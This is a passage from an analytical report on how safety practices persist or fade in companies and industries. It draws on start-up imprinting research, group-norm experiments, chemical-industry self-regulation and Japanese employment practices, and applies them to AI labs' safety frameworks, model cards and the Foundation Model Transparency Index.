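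Whether changing the blueprint caused the trouble depends on why companies changed it. Rigoglioso (2007), summarising the research for Stanford's business school, reports that some companies tightened control over staff under pressure from investors during a financial crunch, and quotes Hannan as saying that such changes were frequently a way to cut costs. A company short of money is more likely to fail whatever it does about its culture. Apart from industry, revenue and age, nothing the researchers measured predicted which companies would change, and in the turnover study the effect remained after they accounted for redundancies, lawsuits, heavy losses and executive departures. These checks make it unlikely that a hidden crisis explains the whole effect, though they can't account for a crisis that founders did not mention.

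The paper doesn't support another claim in Rigoglioso's summary, that bureaucratic and autocratic companies failed most often. Neither type's failure rate differed significantly from that of engineering companies, and the estimate for bureaucracies was lower. The paper does report that no company with a commitment founder failed, but only about a dozen companies began that way.

### Where founders found their blueprints

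Many founders in the Stanford sample borrowed their idea of a proper company from a place they knew. One wanted the family feeling of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, remembering that its co-founder Bill Hewlett still turned hamburgers at the company picnic. In the 1996 sample, 12 of 15 medical technology companies began with a star blueprint, which Baron and colleagues connect with the universities from which such companies recruited their founders and scientists. Where family or friends were key partners in the founding, five companies in six had a commitment blueprint, compared with fewer than 30% overall.

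Founders also talked about former employers in the interviews. One, called Z in the study, had worked at one of Silicon Valley's largest companies and named two former employers as influences on how she organised her own. Her first task as chief executive was to write an employee handbook, and she set up controls suited to a far larger firm. Another founder, who had worked for several big electronics and defence companies, wanted a traditional structure with a vice-president for each function, and named Intel when asked whether he had a model. Both companies kept their bureaucratic blueprint.

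These accounts make it plausible that people carry habits from one company to the next, as they may have done from Google to OpenAI and from OpenAI to Anthropic. But the accounts are weaker evidence than the project's statistics, because the founders chose which influences to mention and nobody compared the new companies with the old ones to see which habits had carried over. A founder can also imitate a famous company without having worked there. Burton, who helped to run the project, remarked that little systematic research had been done on what shapes founders' early choices about staff, because scholars had concentrated on their products, markets and finance.

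### When founders and early employees die

The Stanford researchers could not rule out that struggling companies change their ways because they are struggling. Unexpected deaths avoid this problem because they usually have nothing to do with the business. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) used American tax and employment records on start-ups founded between 1990 and 2015 to find about 25,000 where a member of the original team, aged 60 or under, died within six years of opening. They paired each with a start-up that had no such death but shared its founding year, state, detailed industry and legal form, and had an original team of similar size and age.

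The records do not list a company's founders, so Choi and colleagues inferred them from pay. In a corporation, they counted the three best-paid people among those present from the first quarter as founders. In a sole proprietorship, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. They called everyone else who worked there in the first year an "early joiner". Some of the people they counted as founders will therefore be senior employees who had no part in starting the business.

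Firms whose founder died were about 26% more likely to close within a year, while those that lost an early joiner were 2% more likely to close. Losing an early joiner still reduced employment and revenue by roughly 6% over the next five years, and they had not fully recovered after ten. Among companies that stayed open, the loss of an early joiner reduced employment by 3.5% and the loss of a founder reduced it by 6.9%.

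The study's most telling comparison is with people hired a year later. When an employee who had joined in the second year died, the company shrank a little and then recovered, and within five years the difference was no longer statistically significant. Joining a few months earlier seems to have made someone much harder to replace. This looks very like the brief formative period in the theory of imprinting, although people who join a company in its first year probably differ in other ways from those who join later.

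Choi and colleagues explain the result by "organization capital", meaning a company's norms, routines and unwritten knowledge, which they think the first team creates and carries in its heads. They inferred the role of norms from where the damage was worst, without observing any norms directly. Losing an early joiner did about twice as much harm in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where relationships with particular customers matter more, and did more harm in small teams. Grief among colleagues could explain a short slump, but it's less likely to explain one that lasts ten years and is deeper when the person who died had earned more before joining.

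If they are right, the finding complicates the case for lasting founder effects. People usually take imprinting to mean that a company's early features remain after the people who brought them leave. These start-ups lost something valuable when the person left, and ten years of hiring did not restore it. A habit that depends mainly on the first team will last while they stay and weaken as they leave. AI labs have lost many of their early members, so it matters whether a safety practice had become part of the company's procedures before they left or still depended on a few people insisting on it.

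### Whether influence fades with age and size

Evidence from deaths mostly suggests that founders do not matter less as a company grows, even though more people share the work and written procedures replace personal habits. Choi and colleagues compared deaths in a company's first five years or so with deaths when it was between six and eleven years old. Losing a founder cut employment by 25% in the younger group and 24% in the older one. Losing an early joiner cut it by 6% in the younger group and 10% in the older one.

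Some of that increase may reflect which employees stayed. Low earners tend to leave young companies first, so an early joiner still there after eight years was probably one of the better-paid recruits. But low-earning founders also tend to leave first, and the founders' effect did not grow, so these departures are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, used the same kind of American data and found that employees are more likely to leave when a founder does. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer or were of the same sex as the founder. Kim and Kim suggest that staff and founders grow to suit each other over time, in skills, relationships or culture, which would explain why a founder's departure has more effect in older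 start-ups.

The effect of size is less straightforward. Founders' departures did more damage to staff retention in larger start-ups, but the death of an early team member did more damage to performance where the original team was small, with five or fewer members still active. These results are compatible, because a company can start with a small team and grow large, but they are a reason not to expect influence to decline steadily with headcount. In these studies, "older" means about ten years old and "larger" means large relative to other start-ups, so OpenAI's age and size put it at or beyond the edge of what they cover.

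Early practices may change even while a founder remains, since the founder who introduced a practice may be the person best placed to end it. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* considers whether founders resist change out of attachment to what they built, or whether they are the only people able to organise it. It finds that American start-ups generally became less likely to change after a founder left. Danny Kim, one of its authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that founders have "the authority and the vision to make the changes from within".

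Staff and investors may not easily forgive an existing leader who changes the company's blueprint. In the Stanford data, market growth fell somewhat more when a company changed its blueprint without an outside chief executive. Hannan and colleagues suggest that people expect a new leader to change things, but see the same change by the leader who hired them as a broken promise.

### Change behind a familiar name

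Companies can also change without moving to a different row of the table above, so comparing rows makes their blueprints look more durable than they were. At 94 of the 156 Stanford companies (60%), the founder and the chief executive fell into the same row, yet Hannan and colleagues report that 49% of companies had changed their blueprint. Both figures can hold because 48 of the 94 stayed in the "no clear type" row, where a company can change one of its three answers and remain in the same row.

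A company's staff also changes. At the average turnover of 13% a year, 43% of an original group of employees would remain after six years, and at 26% only 16% would. By then most of the staff know the early days only from what others tell them. They may also be wrong about when a tradition began. One founder in the Stanford sample pointed out that Hewlett-Packard's principles dated from twenty years after the company was founded. Later employees can write down, select or improve a company's founding values, and readers may mistake the result for the original values.

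When companies changed, they most often became more formal. Eight founders had described a bureaucracy, but by the time of the interviews 26 chief executives did, and 12 of those 26 companies had started with an engineering blueprint. A founder's wish for good engineers to check each other's work can become a formal procedure overseen by a manager. It is a matter of judgement whether the procedure preserves the original idea or replaces it, and the same is true when an AI lab turns an informal habit of caution into a written framework. The framework is easier to see and pass on than the habit, but people may be able to follow it without thinking about the problem.

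### From one company to a whole industry

The Stanford researchers could study only companies that had survived long enough to reach ten employees and appear in a directory. They found no sign that the youngest companies in the sample differed from the rest, and the sample was not limited to stable companies, since 21 of the first 100 had closed, left the area, merged or been bought within two years. Excluding companies that failed earlier still distorts the findings, and the researchers' own results show that it makes persistence look more common than it was. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies change their blueprint, and that 30% of those fail, compared with 10% of the others. The survivors will be 45 companies that kept their blueprint and 35 that changed it.

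Employment practices are also a special case. Staff care a great deal about how their employer treats them, and in the Silicon Valley of the 1990s a disappointed engineer could quickly find another job. The penalty for changing a blueprint came largely from employees quitting. The threat of resignations protects a safety practice only if enough employees value it, are hard to replace and would quit over it. Half the companies changed their blueprints despite the penalty, so many leaders will make a change even when it hurts the company.

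Persistence within companies does not ensure persistence across an industry. The commitment blueprint was modeled on Hewlett-Packard, the most revered company in Silicon Valley. None of the companies that began with that blueprint failed, they went public at about three times the rate of engineering companies, and most of them kept the blueprint. But only 11 of the 156 founders chose it and only 10 chief executives described it, so admiration, success and loyalty were not enough to make it the local standard.

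## Experiments and older industries: what newcomers do to a shared rule

Studies of start-ups follow one company at a time, so they cannot show what happens to a rule shared by many companies when newcomers arrive. Psychologists and economists have studied this in laboratories by adding members to a small group, or replacing them one at a time, and watching whether the group keeps its habits. Older industries offer evidence from real companies, which had far more at stake than students in a laboratory, but the companies' behaviour is harder to explain.

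### Passing on an arbitrary judgement

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long a group would keep an unfounded belief. They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room appears to move. People who watched alone typically said that it moved about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell seated newcomers beside confederates, people secretly working for the experimenters, who reported movements of about sixteen inches, and the newcomers went along with them. After each round of judgements one member left and a new participant joined, until the group contained no confederates and, later, no one who had heard them.

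The exaggeration lasted for four or five replacements after the last confederate left, gradually shrinking until people reported roughly what they would have seen alone. Nobody had to challenge the group's belief, because each newcomer settled somewhere between what the others said and what they saw themselves, and the small differences added up. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition, so a belief that lasts must have some value of its own. If each new company found the danger a little less convincing than the last one did, a safety practice could weaken in the same way without any company deciding to abandon it.

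Ten years later Karl Weick and David Gilfillan showed that the conclusion was too strong. In their game, three players had to choose numbers that added up to a target without talking to each other. The experimenters taught the first players one of two effective strategies, one much harder to carry out than the other. As new players replaced the old ones, groups kept the easy strategy but soon dropped the hard one. The easy strategy was as arbitrary as the sixteen-inch estimate, but nothing in the game gave players a reason to prefer a different one, whereas everyone who looked at the light saw something that contradicted the group's estimate.

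Newcomers therefore kept or dropped a strategy depending on how much effort it took. A common format for reporting test results resembles the easy strategy, and a month of testing before each release resembles the hard one. The comparison slightly understates the value of testing, because the hard strategy in the game brought no extra benefit, while testing may prevent a disaster. But most of that benefit would go to people outside the company that paid for the tests, so a newcomer considering only its own finances might well see the two cases as alike.

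In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the moving-light experiment to test whether official standing makes a habit last. Some participants thought they were sitting with another member of the public, while others were told they were working in an organisation. In the most official version, the more experienced person also held the post of "light operator". The more official the setting, the more faithfully participants passed on the exaggerated estimate, the better they kept to it when they later judged alone, and the more they resisted someone who tried to talk them out of it.

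Her later review, Zucker (1987), describes an institutionalised practice as one that people treat as an external fact, like a rule, and that belongs to formal structures rather than to particular people. Making practices formal in this way could address the weakness revealed by the studies of early employees' deaths, where a company's habits seemed to depend on a few people. An AI lab that gives a named post the power to delay a release might stay cautious through more changes of staff than one that relies on a respected colleague to object. However, official standing did not make the estimate more accurate, and a lab could preserve a useless test in the same way. Participants also lost nothing by giving the estimate, so the experiment cannot show whether a job title would protect a practice that loses money.

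### Adding members to a group

An industry that is growing adds companies faster than it replaces them. The economist Roberto Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, published in 2006, studied growth with a game in which every player depends on the least cooperative one. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. The payoffs follow a simple formula:

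Payoff in dollars = 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone picked) − 0.10 × (own number)

If everyone picks 7, each player earns 90 cents, and if everyone picks 1, each earns 30 cents. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by picking a lower number than the rest, so picking 7 works like a convention, not like a restraint that players could profit by breaking. Groups fail at it only because their members doubt that the others will pick 7.

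The larger the group, the harder it is to trust that everyone will pick 7. If a player expects each of the others to pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 has a higher expected payoff than picking 1 only when the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one half. With a single partner, the player needs to think only that the partner is slightly more likely than not to pick 7. With eleven others who choose independently, the player must be about 94% sure of each of them. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern. Fixed pairs settled on 7 in 12 of 14 cases, while in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people the lowest choice fell to 1 after the third round and stayed there.

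Weber proposed that large groups succeed in real life because they start small. He put 12 students in each session. In some sessions, all 12 played from the start. In the others, two students played for several rounds before the rest joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these growing sessions, entrants saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and in three they saw no earlier results. The table shows results from the fourth round that each group played with all 12 members.

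| How the group reached 12 | Sessions | Lowest choice in each session | Players who picked 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at 12 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Grew from 2, entrants saw the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grew from 2, entrants saw no history | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The pairs almost always reached 7 before anyone joined them. Three of the groups with a visible history then stayed at 7 as they grew to full size, which no large group had managed in earlier experiments with this game. Another three had fallen to 1 by the time they had 12 members. A group's lowest choice fell 34 times, and 24 of those drops came in a round when someone new arrived.

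In the sessions without a history, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight players. At least six of the ten entrants in each session picked a number below 7 on their first turn. They had no reason to harm the group, but they could not have known what it had achieved.

One group's lowest choice had dropped by one when new players joined, so members came to expect a drop with each arrival and lowered their choices in advance. Similarly, established companies that expect every new rival to bring looser standards may loosen their own before the rival has done anything.

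The evidence that a visible history helps is only suggestive. Players in a session influence each other, so the safest test treats each session as one observation. On that test, the history groups' advantage over the others falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The evidence on the speed of growth is weaker still, because the main experiment added players slowly in every growing session. In a follow-up, Weber let a participant acting as manager decide how fast to expand. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and their groups' lowest choices fell. Two then started again, expanded more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

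Besides slow growth, voluntary group formation can also produce large cooperative groups. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* describes a similar game in which larger groups earned more and players could merge groups or leave them. Small groups that expected full effort formed and gradually won over doubters, and most communities ended up with large, efficient groups. The option to leave probably matters a good deal, and AI companies only partly have it. A lab can refuse to work with a careless rival, but it would still suffer if the rival's model caused a disaster or turned the public against the industry.

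### A chemical industry promise without penalties

The American chemical industry was in that position in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the main trade association created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. People have described AI companies in all three ways.

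The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company could meet the demand for an "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, the chief executive signed the result, and the association expelled nobody. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

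*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three problems that self-regulation programmes face. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection). Members may join without doing the required work (moral hazard). Other companies may stay outside and benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox looked for these problems in government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, and 130 of these firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and estimated how much a plant would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry. They counted a firm as dirty if its plants emitted more than that.

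Large firms, well-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals had the most to lose from a bad reputation, and they were more likely to join. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join, as adverse selection predicts, although members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years, but the companies that had promised reductions did not lead the decline. King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a smokescreen by making a company harder to single out, and that outsiders may have turned their attention to non-members.

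The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the estimate. They also compared members' progress with that of similar non-members year by year. Members did worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for fixed differences between firms. The adjusted calculation relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results give good reason to doubt that the programme helped, but weaker reason to think it did harm.

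Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticised King and Lenox for relying partly on companies' own figures for changes in output, which are unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their second criticism was that King and Lenox had not fully accounted for companies choosing whether to join. To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used pressures on a company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey demand cleaner production from a company there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the demand does not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. Using this method and data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they still found no reduction in pollution for a given size of workforce. In some versions of the calculation, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to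 that of comparable plants.

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A simpler method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66. The larger figure depends on the assumption that pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join, but such pressure might also lead a company to repair its equipment. The researchers also report a bigger fall in accidents related to the programme's codes than in accidents of all kinds, which is hard to explain unless the estimates are imprecise. The smaller figure is easier to believe, and it still implies a useful effect.

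Accidents and pollution probably differ because of who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. Companies therefore already want to prevent explosions, and shared advice helps them do it. If that is right, AI companies would probably keep precautions against failures that embarrass them or lose them customers more readily than precautions against harm to everyone else.

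The programme did achieve its founders' most obvious aim. When one chemical company has an accident, investors may mark down the others as well. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the new programme began. Self-regulation can thus protect an industry's reputation without changing the conduct that damaged it. Fishermen who agree to limit their catches need fish stocks to survive, but a trade association can satisfy its members by improving what the public thinks.

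### Whether penalties would have helped

In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared the environmental programmes of four trade associations. They found that programmes without explicit penalties tended to attract the more polluting companies in their industries, while a programme that could expel members for failing to comply did not. The threat of expulsion presumably deters companies that want the credit for joining without complying. With four programmes, however, it is hard to know whether the penalties or something else about the industry made the difference.

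The nuclear industry is another case where enforcement seems to have worked. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Very few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator that could close plants backed the institute. Twice the institute passed its own assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

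The chemical industry eventually tightened its rules. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by pointing to a modernised management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his study with Lenox contributed directly to improving Responsible Care. Weak pledges can therefore become stricter, and independent measurement can help.

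Outside checks may not be enough, however. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after certification became compulsory in 2005. They compared changes at members' plants with changes at other plants and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Perhaps the programme had already prevented the accidents it could. Certifiers may also have mostly checked management systems, which can be in good order while equipment deteriorates, and certification is not in itself a penalty.

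### Safety in numbers in Japan

Responsible Care had few sanctions of any kind. Permanent employment in Japan had no formal sanctions, but strong public disapproval of breaches protected it. Large companies hired young men straight from school or university with an unwritten promise to keep them until retirement age. Employers developed the practice in the 1920s to hold on to scarce workers and extended it after the Second World War to calm militant unions. By the 1980s, many Japanese people saw it as an expression of national character.

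In *Safety in Numbers*, Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001) studied what happened to permanent employment in Japan when the economy stagnated in the 1990s. They followed listed companies from 1990 to 1997 and counted a company as breaking with the practice if its workforce shrank by at least 5% in a year. Their earlier draft, *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan*, gives figures for 1,638 companies in 18 industries.

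| Year | Companies that cut staff by 5% or more | Companies that cut staff by 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1991 | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 1992 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| 1994 | 15.9% | 7.4% |
| 1995 | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| 1996 | 24.0% | 7.1% |
| 1997 | 22.2% | 7.5% |

By 1997 more than half of the companies had cut their staff by 5% or more at least once. Companies with low profits and falling sales were the most likely to make cuts. But at first, large, old and prestigious companies held back even when they were losing money, as did companies that paid high wages. Companies with more foreign shareholders cut sooner, which Ahmadjian and Robinson attribute to American and European investors who did not share the local idea of what an employer owes its staff.

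Respected companies became less reluctant to cut jobs as cuts became common. The first companies to break the rule were heavily criticized. When the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees in 1993 to choose between retirement and dismissal, newspapers treated it as the beginning of the end for permanent employment, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements went almost unnoticed. Ahmadjian and Robinson call this "safety in numbers". A company that expected not to be singled out could cut jobs even if it didn't believe the practice had become respectable.

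Their estimates suggest that, for a company with an average record of losses, large size stopped discouraging job cuts once an average of about 15% of companies a year had cut jobs over the previous three years. The average for 1993 to 1995 was about 16%. Size stopped holding large companies back before most companies had cut jobs.

That threshold is rough, because all companies in a given year faced nearly the same number of recent cuts. Eight years of data contain only about eight different levels of "safety", so anything else that wore down the older companies during the decade would look much the same. Ahmadjian and Robinson checked the most obvious alternative, that large companies had more money and took longer to run out of it. Money mattered, but the effect of other companies' cuts remained. For cuts of 10% or more, which stayed rare, the effect mostly disappeared. They think this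 is because such large cuts still stood out, which fits their explanation, but the result could also mean that the effect was weaker than it seemed.

Later research disputes how much of the practice disappeared. Kambayashi and Kato (2012), in *Trends in Long-term Employment and Job Security*, compared 25 years of government surveys and found that established Japanese employees in their thirties and early forties were about as likely as before to keep their jobs for another ten years. *Race to the Bottom?* likewise argues that lifetime employment is intact, and points out that it never covered more than about a third of workers. The findings can be reconciled, because a company can shrink by 5% through hiring freezes, early retirement and transfers to affiliates while its core employees stay. The promise may therefore have been narrowed to fewer people instead of being withdrawn. Counts of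 broken AI pledges also need to separate pledges that were narrowed from those that were withdrawn.

### Which conditions hold for AI companies

None of the industrial evidence is mainly about newcomers. Ahmadjian and Robinson included only companies that were listed on the stock market throughout the period, so the companies that abandoned permanent employment were the ones that had upheld it. In the chemical industry, firms that joined the programme after 1990 were much like existing members, and King and Lenox found no influx of heavy polluters, but the rule was weak from the start. If AI follows these industries, the first labs may weaken their own practices as much as later companies do.

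The laboratory evidence isolates the effect of newcomers, but only in groups where nobody could profit by defecting. Players in Weber's game earned less if they undercut the others, whereas an AI company that skips a month of testing may win customers. Even so, four of the nine groups that grew slowly with a visible history had fallen to the lowest choice by their fourth round at full size. The other five are closer to a best case than to a forecast of how costly precautions would hold up as a company or industry grows.

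AI companies also entered faster and with less information than the entrants to Weber's successful groups. Several later entrants already existed when Anthropic published the first safety framework, so the practice had no time to settle among a few companies before others arrived. Weber's entrants saw how the group had actually behaved. Newcomers to AI could read the framework, but a published pledge does not show whether a company has kept it. These newcomers therefore fall somewhere between his two kinds of growing group.

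The small number of frontier developers both helps and hurts a shared norm. The public can notice when one of a dozen companies drops a practice, as it noticed Pioneer, and a large company has more reason to protect its industry's reputation when it makes up much of the industry. But if two of twelve companies drop a practice, that is already 17%. The Japanese threshold need not apply to AI, and a company could probably hide less easily behind two rivals than behind two hundred. Still, a small industry can go in a single year from one conspicuous departure to enough departures that other companies commonly use them as an excuse.

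High stakes do not guarantee that a shared rule will last either. A disaster caused by one AI developer could harm them all, so each has a reason to care about the weakest, as in Weber's game. Nuclear operators acted on a similar fear, but they also had limited competition and a regulator that could close their plants. AI companies made their early pledges while racing one another, without such a regulator.

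The largest difference may be what outsiders can measure. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promise because American law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before the industry made the promise. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record of how carefully each company tests its models, so researchers have to rely largely on documents the companies publish about themselves.

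## Model cards: counts of published documents

Model cards are the most common of these documents and the easiest to study in bulk. Anyone can check whether and when a company published one and which sections it filled in.

### From two pages to a system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Eight of the nine worked at Google. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it in January 2019, so later writers give either year. Organisations were using machine learning in medicine, hiring and policing, but buyers had no good way to find out where a model failed. For example, people learned that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women only after the systems were in use.

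Mitchell and colleagues wanted each released model to come with a one- or two-page record in nine sections: the model's basic details, its intended uses, the factors that might affect its performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers would report results separately for each relevant group, and for combinations such as age and race, because a good average can hide poor performance for a minority. A similar problem had arisen in car crash testing, where engineers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries.

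The proposal let developers keep proprietary training techniques private, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in the template that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". They also thought companies had a selfish reason to take part, since buyers could compare models once cards became standard. A basic card is a convention in the sense of the payoff tables above, because it takes little to produce and becomes more useful as others adopt it.

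The model card template had no dedicated place for safety evaluations, according to *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results. Model cards grew out of fairness research rather than fears about advanced AI. If they show a founder effect, the founders were a different group from the people who later wrote safety frameworks.

System cards extend the idea from the model to the product. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising them, on the argument that risk depends on the model and on the data, filters, tools and interface around it. They compare a model to an engine, which can't move without the rest of the car. A system card should describe the system and its intended use, the model and its data, the test results, and the known limitations and biases.

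Companies use the name for quite different documents. Meta's 22 system cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are reports on safety testing, and OpenAI includes results from outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Google publishes model cards and separate safety documents, while Microsoft writes "transparency notes". *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 other model cards and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels.

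### Cards on Hugging Face

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, built model cards into its pages after people behind the original model card paper moved there from Google. The practice thus spread partly because staff who believed in it changed employers, as the theory of normative pressure predicts.

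*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early baseline. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face held 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to find which sections each developer had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
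|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote down what they already knew. Anyone who has trained a model can describe the training, but testing it and working out its limits takes extra effort. Weick and Gilfillan's players similarly kept the easy strategy and dropped the hard one. Model-building software generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections automatically, so even that count overstates the developers' effort.

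Developers who reported test results tended to give averages over a whole test set, the habit that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to end. By 2022, developers had therefore adopted the format much more widely than its central idea.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card increases a model's downloads. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes per card. They then compared those models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose moderately. If that holds generally, developers have a reason to write cards even when nobody requires them.

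Chae and colleagues did a similar count for the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific content and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. The rise in safety content since 2022 is probably real, but the two studies are hard to compare because the earlier one covered every card on the site, the later one covered only the most popular models, and the researchers searched for different things.

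Chae and colleagues' figure of 21.2% for use policies leaves out Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Counting it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out is defensible because a rule that users never see is unlikely to restrain them, but it means that the figure measures how many models come with a visible policy.

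The topics covered in safety content have also changed. Information security was the most common, appearing in the cards of 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256. Harmful bias, the original reason for model cards, came third with 183. The vocabulary of severe risk has evidently spread well beyond the first labs. However, these are keyword counts, so they measure whether a developer mentioned a risk, not whether anyone tested for it. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without saying how the developer had tested the model or under what conditions it had failed.

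A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its developer wrote about safety. The identity of the developer mattered more. Meta and Google used many of the safety keywords, while Alibaba used few. Such habits could be imprints, or they could persist because staff reuse last year's template, and data from a single point in time cannot distinguish the two. The pattern also doesn't divide clearly between old and new companies. The models of DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI ranged from sparsely to extensively documented.

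The lack of any link with popularity is hard to reconcile with the experiment on downloads. Users may care whether a model has a card, since they need instructions, but not what it contains about biological weapons. In that case, user demand would encourage developers to publish cards but not to include safety information.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what companies disclose both in and outside their model cards. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model, such as whether the company discloses its sources of training data or the results of its risk tests, and give one point for each adequate disclosure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in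 2025.

Those averages are hard to read as a rise and a fall because the method changed. In 2023 the researchers searched public sources for information on ten companies. In 2024 they scored 14 companies and asked each to submit a report, which could include information the company had not disclosed before, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Companies disclosed new information for 16.6 questions on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. As in the chemical industry, outside measurement seems to have drawn out information that voluntary promises had not.

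For 2025 the researchers kept nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. They made several questions harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a general description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image company Midjourney also lowered the average when they entered the Index in 2025 with an average score of 21.5. Without them the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop from 58. The rest reflects harder questions, a different mix of older companies and real reductions in what companies disclose.

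The table shows the companies most relevant here. The last three columns give the share of points each company earned on three topics in 2025. A dash means the Index did not score the company that year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
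| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

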